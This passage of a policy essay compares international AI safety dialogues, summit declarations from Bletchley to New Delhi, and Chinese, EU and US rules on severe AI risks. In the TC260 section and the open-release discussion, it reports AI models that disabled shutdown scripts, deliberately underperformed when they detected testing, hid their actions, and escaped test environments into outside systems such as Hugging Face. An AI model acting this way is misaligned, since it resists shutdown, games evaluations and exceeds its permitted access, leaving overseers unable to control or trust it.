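In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) gave advice on running meetings like IDAIS, drawing on Pugwash, track II diplomacy handbooks and their own experience. Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum and signed the first IDAIS statement, which appeared on the same day as the advice. The paper recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem, follow the rules of the dialogue and look beyond official positions, and IDAIS's organisers did not try to assemble a representative sample. The paper also recommends a narrow subject. If US–China relations come up, facilitators can ask everyone to set them aside, although Guest and colleagues call this a difficult trade-off because those questions matter too.

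This advice helps organisers reach agreement, but it makes the agreement weak evidence of what other scientists think. Suppose China has 10,000 AI researchers and only 3% of them fear a catastrophe. Organisers could still choose 15 participants from 300 worried people. The same 15 might sign the same text if 90% of researchers feared a catastrophe, so the statement doesn't show how common the fear is. The interviews in which many Chinese researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen are a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

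Many of the same people also took part in every project. Of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, 8 had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang are among its advisers. Guest and colleagues point out that repeated meetings build trust, which is a good reason to invite people back. But because of this overlap, the five IDAIS statements, two Singapore documents, the Global Call and the international report are much weaker evidence than nine independent findings would be.

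The signatures show that some eminent Chinese scientists, not only Western ones, fear AI catastrophe. They are harder to dismiss as politeness when a statement asks for something the signers' government might not welcome. China's government guards its sovereignty closely, yet in Beijing the head of a Chinese AI company and a former Chinese vice foreign minister signed a call to make access to foreign markets depend on an international audit of national rules.

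Guest and colleagues expected the Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than the Americans had to theirs, which could limit what the Chinese participants said and affect how others understood it. They noted the same imbalance at Pugwash. Such ties can be an advantage, because a scientist who advises officials may be able to persuade them. But they also make a signature harder to interpret, since the scientist may be expressing a personal fear, testing an idea for the government, or both.

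The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts do not mention fairness, freedom of speech or government surveillance of citizens. The participants showed that people can agree on safety while leaving these subjects out, but they did not test whether the agreement would hold if they discussed them. Some of the proposed measures involve these subjects anyway. The London signatories asked developers to check users' identities and monitor for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy". A Chinese official and an American civil liberties lawyer would probably disagree about which safeguards are appropriate, since the same system could be used to identify terrorists or dissidents.

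Guest and colleagues also warned that dialogues could do harm. Participants might leave more impressed by AI's power than by its dangers and hurry to build it, or they might pass on technical knowledge that helps a rival. People at home might accuse them of consorting with an adversary, as happened to some Pugwash scientists. To reduce these risks, Guest and colleagues suggest discussing concepts more than technical details, inviting people from third countries, and keeping military uses of AI off the agenda because they encourage each side to think about winning. Leaving out military uses keeps a meeting friendly, but it removes a subject on which governments are least willing to trust each other.

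They saw one benefit that doesn't depend on how representative the participants are. American and Chinese developers may each neglect safety because they assume the other side will too. A public statement shows both that some influential people on the other side want precautions. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, another of their historical examples, biologists discussed the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health went on to adopt the biologists' recommendations. But that agency paid for much of the research and could make safety a condition of its grants. No public body has comparable power over the companies that build frontier models in both countries.

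### How Chinese officials responded

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers had an interest in reporting this, and officials are usually polite to famous guests. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met a vice-minister of science and technology and the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who is a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI reports that the official summaries don't identify which risks they discussed.

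Official Chinese statements sometimes resemble those of the scientists, but not always because of them. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Premier Li Qiang argued in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, and a year later the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai called for AI to remain "under human control". The dialogues may have reinforced this position, but they cannot have started it.

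The red lines have had a clearer influence on technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, published a risk framework that month with red lines and early-warning levels for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The framework roughly combines the Beijing list with the Venice thresholds. Concordia AI co-wrote it, so the idea had spread only among people who already knew each other. Outside China, the World Economic Forum (2025) also linked its proposed limits on AI behaviour to the Beijing statement.

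Some signatories work close to the institutions that make Chinese policy. Wei Kai's academy, CAICT, helps set technical standards and collects safety commitments from Chinese companies. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed. The updated commitments mention preventing risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI found they did not define these risks. Xue, Zeng and Yao hold leading positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An official of the national planning agency has confirmed that the association's founders had government support.

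Governments have also used the scientists' vocabulary for other purposes. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a global public good. Li said in Shanghai that AI itself should be an international public good, by which he mainly meant that poorer countries should have access to it. The difference appeared again in 2026, when the UN collected over 1,500 written submissions for its dialogue on AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups that took part ranked safety first, but governments ranked help with building AI capacity first. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and a use of AI that preserves liberty.

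## International AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The scientists' statements do not commit any government to anything. Governments have signed their own texts at four AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. None of these texts is binding, but each lists its signatories, so readers can track which governments accepted which wording and which stopped signing.

| Text | Signatories | African countries among them | Phrase on catastrophic harm |
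|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 3 | "severe risks" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 7 | None |
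| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 12 | None |

Between the first summit and the last, the number of countries signing roughly tripled and the references to catastrophe disappeared.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the United States, China and the other signatories wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called many AI risks "inherently international" and therefore best handled through cooperation. On the five levels of agreement, they accepted that the outcome would be bad and, more cautiously, that the risk was real. They did not commit to any specific sacrifice to reduce it,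 and the text recommends "pro-innovation" regulation and allows each country to follow its own approach.

The Bletchley Declaration is probably the most quoted evidence that states that disagree on AI ethics can agree on avoiding catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paragraph before the one on frontier models, the same governments, including China, agreed on the need to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and called all these issues "critically important". Because they agreed on safety and ethics together, in equally general terms, the declaration doesn't show that safety was easier to agree on.

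The Seoul summit produced two texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), which mentions "democratic values" but not catastrophe. The next day a larger group of ministers adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is much more specific about danger than any of the other texts. The ministers described two sources of "severe risks":

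- a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- a model that evades human oversight, for example through deception, or by replicating itself without explicit human permission

This is close to what the scientists had written in Beijing two months before. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

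China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministerial statement, The Independent reported. The hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China's reasons for not signing are unclear. The references to human rights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since China accepted similar language at Bletchley and again in Paris. It may have disliked the plan for thresholds or its exclusion from the leaders' session. If thresholds were the obstacle, China declined to sign just as the discussion moved from general dangers towards particular measures, where the claim of common ground most needs support.

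### The refusals in Paris

The French government wanted a more optimistic summit. It invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion of investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. A short paragraph on trust and safety praises the two earlier summits, but the only risk it names is to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

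China signed. The United States and Britain did not, and the reasons they gave were very different.

The American government declined to explain its decision, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (*Remarks*, Vance, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.

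Britain objected that the text did too little. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the official explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

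Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text. A trade association welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The official explanation is at least plausible, because people worried about catastrophe also disliked the statement. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

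The Paris text didn't ask anyone to say that an AI catastrophe would be bad, so neither refusal was a rejection of that claim. Vance's speech is better evidence of disagreement, because he clearly thought that governments paid too much attention to safety and that precautions would cost too much. But he didn't argue that a catastrophe would be acceptable.

### The New Delhi declaration

A year later the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, while "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear at all. Governments had written at Bletchley that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent", but in New Delhi they wrote only that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

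Eight days before the summit, the Council of the EU sent European delegates a revised draft (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). It is almost identical to the final version and also has nothing on risk, so this caution was not a last-minute concession. Neither text shows who decided to leave risk out or whether anyone objected.

Brookings found the American endorsement noteworthy because the administration had refused to sign in Paris and had withdrawn from several international organisations. The New Delhi text lacks most of what had reportedly bothered Washington. It does not mention gender equality, linguistic diversity or the UN, and it includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. The remaining passage on energy is about the need for efficient AI systems and does not mention the climate.

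Despite the endorsement, the administration still opposed international rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the White House science office told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that the administration had said so many times. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and described the dangers that safety policies address as speculative. He rejected parts of AI ethics and AI safety for much the same reason: he expected both to justify central control.

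Supporters of the common-ground claim could argue that the summits have never tested it fairly. Governments dropped the contested ethical language between Paris and New Delhi and regained two signatures, but they had already dropped the warning about catastrophe. No summit has offered all these countries a short text covering only the two severe risks the Seoul ministers named. Given what Kratsios said about safety, the United States might well have refused such a text in 2026.

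### Changes of government

If differences between national cultures decided who signed, the pattern should be fairly stable, because cultures change slowly. It wasn't.

| Country | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (Biden) | Yes (Biden) | No (Trump) | Yes (Trump) |
| Britain | Yes (Sunak) | Yes (Sunak) | No (Starmer) | Yes (Starmer) |
| China | Yes (Xi) | No (Xi) | Yes (Xi) | Yes (Xi) |
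| India | Yes (Modi) | Yes (Modi) | Yes (Modi) | Yes (Modi) |
| Brazil | Yes (Lula) | No (Lula) | Yes (Lula) | Yes (Lula) |

The United States changed presidents in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, but its culture cannot have changed much. The division in Paris is also hard to explain as a clash of civilisations. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, while China, France and India did, as did Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which are culturally close to Britain.

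The American case most strongly supports a political explanation. The British case is weaker because both the text and the government had changed. Rishi Sunak's government, which had made safety the subject of the first summit, might also have turned down a statement with so little about security. China changed its answer without a new leader, and the Trump administration did the same within a single year. Governments evidently also consider what a text contains, who wrote it and what else they want from the host.

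Values still matter even if the explanation is political. Vance's complaints about censorship and ideological bias concerned whose values AI should follow, and many Americans disagreed with him. The summits suggest that such disagreements exist within countries as well as between them, so one election can change which side represents a country in negotiations. This makes a permanent cultural barrier less likely, but it also means that a promise made by one administration may last only until the next.

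### Access first

Developing countries have put other goals, such as access to AI, ahead of avoiding catastrophe. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris summit that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, above all in the global South, where computing power, skills, data and money were scarcest. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement asking for AI rules that would both reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists minimising risks as one of five areas for action, alongside benefits, capabilities, investment and cooperation.

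The gap they complain about is large. Brookings, citing a UN scientific panel, reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a similar concentration in advanced chips.

Developing countries also want a say in the rules. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for real steps to reduce disparities in infrastructure and skills. China warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China has its own reasons for taking up this cause, but the description fits the Seoul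 leaders' session quite well, since every country there was rich.

From this position, a programme to prevent catastrophe can look like a way to keep other countries behind. A limit on the most powerful models currently binds only the few countries able to build them, but it would stop others from catching up. Rules against models that anyone can download would hurt people who cannot afford to train their own. India has long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. The UN secretary-general has used similar language about AI, warning in a speech of a world of "haves" and "have-nots". The suspicion has some basis in recent policy. Kratsios himself complained that the Biden administration's rule on exporting chips and models had put India in a "supposed second tier".

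Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He then announced American loans, a World Bank fund and a corps of technical volunteers to help those countries adopt American technology. His argument is close to the one developing countries make themselves, but he was also trying to sell American technology, and a country that runs its hospitals on imported American systems may still have little say over how they work. His complaint also resembles the ethicists' charge that attention to safety displaces attention to present harms, although the present harm he describes is a lack of AI.

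AI catastrophes would reach poorer countries too. An engineered virus would cross their borders, and they have fewer hospitals to treat the sick. They would probably also wait longer for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, only about one African in ten was fully vaccinated. Cyberattacks would hit older software, with fewer people available to repair it. The leaders in Seoul recognised that "all states will be affected" by the benefits and risks of AI, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning.

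I think the reply is correct about the danger but leaves the question of cost open.

Suppose a government with 50 million citizens expects new AI tools to save 20,000 of them a year, mostly people who cannot reach a doctor. A safety rule would delay the tools by a year but make an AI-assisted pandemic less likely. Such a pandemic would kill 1% of the population, or 500,000 people, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of the pandemic by more than 4 percentage points. In a rich country of the same size, where the tools would save only 2,000 people a year, a cut of more than 0.4 points would be enough. The two governments could therefore disagree about the rule even if both valued every life equally.

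The rich country could change the other country's answer by paying for doctors or by giving it supervised early access to the tools. Countries that would suffer from an AI accident in California or Shanghai also have good reason to want a say in how companies there prevent one.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits produced one lasting source of shared evidence. At Bletchley, the British government announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, according to its statement to the UK Parliament. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition shortly before Paris, and the second about two weeks before New Delhi. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

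Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over its content. The report found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods of managing those risks were improving but still insufficient.

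China, Britain and the EU backed both editions. The United States backed the first but declined to back the second. Its withdrawal is hard to explain by culture, for the same reason that its refusal in Paris is.

A government that backs the AI report and nominates an adviser to it can still ignore its conclusions. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, which makes the findings awkward to disown later. They were not asked to do this for the AI report, so the experts could write more freely. In February 2026 China, Britain and the EU supported this long report on the risks of AI and also endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

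### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has since set up a scientific panel with a broader membership. Its 40 experts come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so its conclusions are not fully independent of the other report's. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. According to Brookings, the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

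The panel presented its report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent working-level officials. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion saw the session as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

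In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. These would take governments to the fourth and fifth levels of agreement. He also called for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in these countries' AI capacity was a "rounding error" by comparison.

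Before the session, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) had described its central question as whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm. Afterwards the two chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

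- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity
- the need to close gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills
- respect for human rights, and in particular the protection of children
- stronger international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

The list includes human rights but not catastrophe. This is evidence against the common-ground claim, at least as a description of what governments say when nearly all of them are taking part. The evidence isn't strong, because the list is the chairs' own summary and its items are so general that even a government that imprisons its critics can agree that human rights matter.

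Child protection may be the more interesting item. Guterres proposed a pledge that companies would test any system children can access and never let AI generate sexual images of children. G7 leaders had called for similar measures in June. Even Kratsios, while rejecting global governance in New Delhi, wanted American law to protect children from AI. Governments that disagreed on whether to mention catastrophe all seemed willing to mention child protection, although it belongs to AI ethics.

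The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session the General Assembly has authorised so far. Meanwhile, the two largest AI powers are gathering supporters separately. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The following month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai.

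## Which severe risks Chinese, American and European rules have in common

Domestic rules are a better guide than summit declarations to what each government fears, because governments write them mainly for their own companies and officials, whereas they write declarations partly for each other. China, the European Union and the United States all have documents that list severe risks from AI, and the lists overlap a good deal. But governments sometimes use the same name for different fears, and they don't always require anyone to act on the risks they list.

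### China's framework from 2024 to 2026

The most detailed official list of AI risks in China comes from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the national internet regulator. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version was meant to promote consensus and coordination among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European office that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after issuing rules on generative AI, the regulator did not hurry to add further binding rules. The regulator keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

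Each version treats loss of control more seriously than the last. In 2024 the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. In 2025 it added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and adopted a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

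The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes behavior that has reportedly already occurred. Some models kept running when users told them to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 also warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people might not be able to predict and control its speed and direction.

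The committee has never separated safety from ethics as the common-ground claim does. Version 1.0 classed a future loss of control as an ethical risk, together with discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. Version 3.0 splits loss of control between two categories. It counts deceiving testers or taking unauthorised access as a defect of the model, but groups AI escaping human control altogether with AI's effects on society, culture and ethics. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the previous version guarded the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A European official would readily agree on protecting humanity's long-term survival, but might ask what Wang meant by social stability.

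The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is also broader than the English phrase. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. In general use, the word covers both a machine that stops following its rules, such as a delivery robot that leaves its route, and people who can no longer manage the machine. In guidelines of May 2026, the Chinese regulator listed "operational loss of control" of AI agents alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which seems closer to the robot example than to an AI takeover. The term alone is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials fear a takeover, and the passages on self-replication and self-improvement are much better evidence.

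TC260's principles also call innovation the "first priority" and allow for some mistakes in supervised trials, so TC260 does not oppose rapid development. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The framework isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state television programme *News 1+1* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. A company that ignored it would be taking a risk. But in a state television report republished by China National Radio (2026), an official of the regulator's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. China has nearly 1,000 large language models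 to test, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

The law professor Zheng Youde thinks version 3.0 gives Chinese and American experts something concrete to compare. In a Chinese-language column on how the two countries could prevent loss of control (2026), he treats what models have already done, the risk that they will do it elsewhere, and the choice of policy as separate questions. The escape into Hugging Face is a fact, but it does not settle whether anyone should pause research. He also notes that the American companies that warn most loudly have kept building, and he suspects that some of them use talk of safety to strengthen their own position.

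### Lists from Shanghai and Brussels

In July 2025, two more lists appeared, one in Shanghai and one in Brussels. The Shanghai list, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, includes dangers taken from the scientists' red lines and adds large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

The framework examines three things for each danger: where people will use the model, who might cause the harm, and what the model can do. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software is less dangerous on an isolated computer than when a criminal uses it with internet access. When the laboratory tested existing models, none exceeded its warning level for cyberattacks, but most exceeded the one for persuasion because they could change people's opinions quite effectively. The testers could not rule out that most models had also exceeded the warning level for biology and chemistry.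 The framework binds only developers who choose to adopt it.

The European list belongs to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published. It requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four "systemic risks":

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier to cause, or much worse.
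- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence:* a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power stations or hospitals.
- *Harmful manipulation:* a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

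Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they have done so. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so European law, like TC260, puts safety and ethics in one category, though for different reasons. The Code also lists further risks to consider, including discrimination, privacy and concentration of power.

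The European list has already had influence outside Europe. METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the Code's safety chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer.

### The three systems side by side

American rules on severe risks come mostly from the states. Laws in California and New York measure catastrophe by deaths and financial losses, and require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Neither law lists risks the way the Code does, but the events they define as catastrophic involve many of the same risks.

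The US federal government has done less. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

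In the table, "binding" means that an AI developer has a specific legal duty related to the risk. General criminal law does not count, since making a plague or breaking into a power grid is a crime everywhere.

| Risk | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN help | TC260: AI helps terrorists or amateurs to make weapons of mass destruction. Guidance | Code: AI makes attacks or accidents much easier or much worse. Binding through the AI Act | State laws: AI contributes to mass casualties or huge losses from such a weapon. Binding in California and New York |
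| Cyberattack | TC260: unskilled people launch complex attacks, or agents attack on their own initiative. Guidance | Code: AI enables large, sophisticated attacks. Binding through the AI Act | State laws: a model causes harm on the same scale with little human oversight. Binding. The 2026 federal order is voluntary |
| Loss of control | TC260: from an agent that exceeds its permissions to AI that escapes human control. Guidance | Code: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Binding through the AI Act | California: a model evades its developer or user and causes harm on the same scale. Binding. No equivalent federal duty |
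| Mass manipulation | TC260: fake news and "cognitive warfare". Guidance. Content rules also ban some political persuasion. Binding | Code: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Binding through the AI Act | Not in the two state laws. The Constitution protects most political persuasion |
| Threats to social stability or ideology | Content rules: material that undermines state power, national unity or social stability. Binding | Not one of the four risks. The Code mentions hateful or illegal content and harm to democracy as further risks to consider | Not in the two state laws. Federal agencies may buy only language models they consider ideologically neutral. Binding on suppliers |
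| Concentration of power | TC260: other states use a technological monopoly to cut off supplies. Guidance | Not one of the four risks. The Code mentions it as a further risk to consider | Not in the two state laws |
| Open release of models | TC260: users can remove safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. Guidance | AI Act: the most capable open models lose exemptions that other open models have. Binding | No separate duty in the two state laws. Federal policy encourages open models |

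The first three rows are the most alike. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) also finds that TC260 recognises both main routes to catastrophe: AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes control. Agreeing on the scale of harm need not be very difficult either, because the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan and California's definition of catastrophic risk both include damage that reaches, or nearly reaches, billions of dollars.

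The duties are much less alike. China's binding rules for AI developers mainly concern content. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their systems from producing anything that incites people to overthrow the state. China addresses engineered pandemics and runaway AI in non-binding guidance. California's SB 53 imposes legal duties for catastrophic risks and has no rule about a model's political opinions. China's approach could change. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law, The Straits Times reports. For now, the three systems overlap most on catastrophic risks, where Chinese developers have the fewest specific duties.

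A rule can be binding without being strict. California's law requires a company to publish its plan and follow it, but doesn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model under a weak plan. A Chinese company with no formal duty under TC260's framework may worry more about the official who will eventually assess it.

The row on concentration of power covers different concerns under one heading. European drafters might have a very powerful company or government in mind. TC260's entry is about supply chains, and lists export controls and other unilateral measures by "individual countries" as a safety risk because they could deprive China of chips and software. Washington calls those same controls a safety measure. Both governments would agree to "prevent dangerous concentrations of AI power", but they would then disagree about whether this applied to export controls on chips.

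Open release is a more practical disagreement, and each government can cite good examples for whichever policy suits its companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about misuse of open-source models in the second version of TC260's framework. The third version prohibits some ways of downloading and using them, according to a fuller transcript of the *News 1+1* discussion (2026). But TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily audit them and users can't adjust their safeguards. After the July incident, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with an open Chinese model because more tightly restricted American ones were less useful for the job. A month later another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British test environment.

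### What each government means by manipulation

The EU's Code targets influence that bypasses or deceives people, particularly when they do not know it is happening. China's rules also cover deception, but they reach much further. TC260's first framework warned of fake news and social media bots, and of AI that helps outsiders interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. China's binding content rules ban certain messages whether they are true or false.

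Suppose a chatbot openly and accurately tells a million Chinese users what soldiers did around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. It does not pretend to be human and uses nobody's personal data. Chinese officials would treat this as a serious threat to social stability. It would hardly count as manipulation under the European definition, and an American court would almost certainly call it protected speech. If a safety agreement required each side to stop "harmful manipulation", China could cite it to demand that American companies block the chatbot, and the United States could cite it to accuse China of using AI for censorship.

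American and European rules also differ on manipulation. In 2024 California banned certain deceptive AI-made material about elections. The maker of a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris sued, and that October a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated freedom of speech. The video would probably not be a systemic risk under the Code, but the case shows why American legislators have difficulty requiring companies to prevent manipulation. OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in its own safety framework but stopped doing so in 2025.

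States may still be able to agree on the clearest cases. Probably no government would want thousands of bots to pose as neighbours and use stolen medical records to frighten its population away from vaccination during an epidemic. States could adopt a narrow ban on covert AI campaigns by one government against another country's public, without restricting what each does at home. But several governments would have to give up something they already do, and states would have to trace campaigns designed to hide their origin.

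### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is one systematic attempt to measure such overlaps. It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, including government orders, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. It leaves out international declarations in order to study what each side says to its own audience.

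The researchers read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages with the risks and policies mentioned in them. Two of the researchers then independently judged the overlap on each subject and resolved any disagreements through discussion. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to a different understanding or emphasis.

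| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

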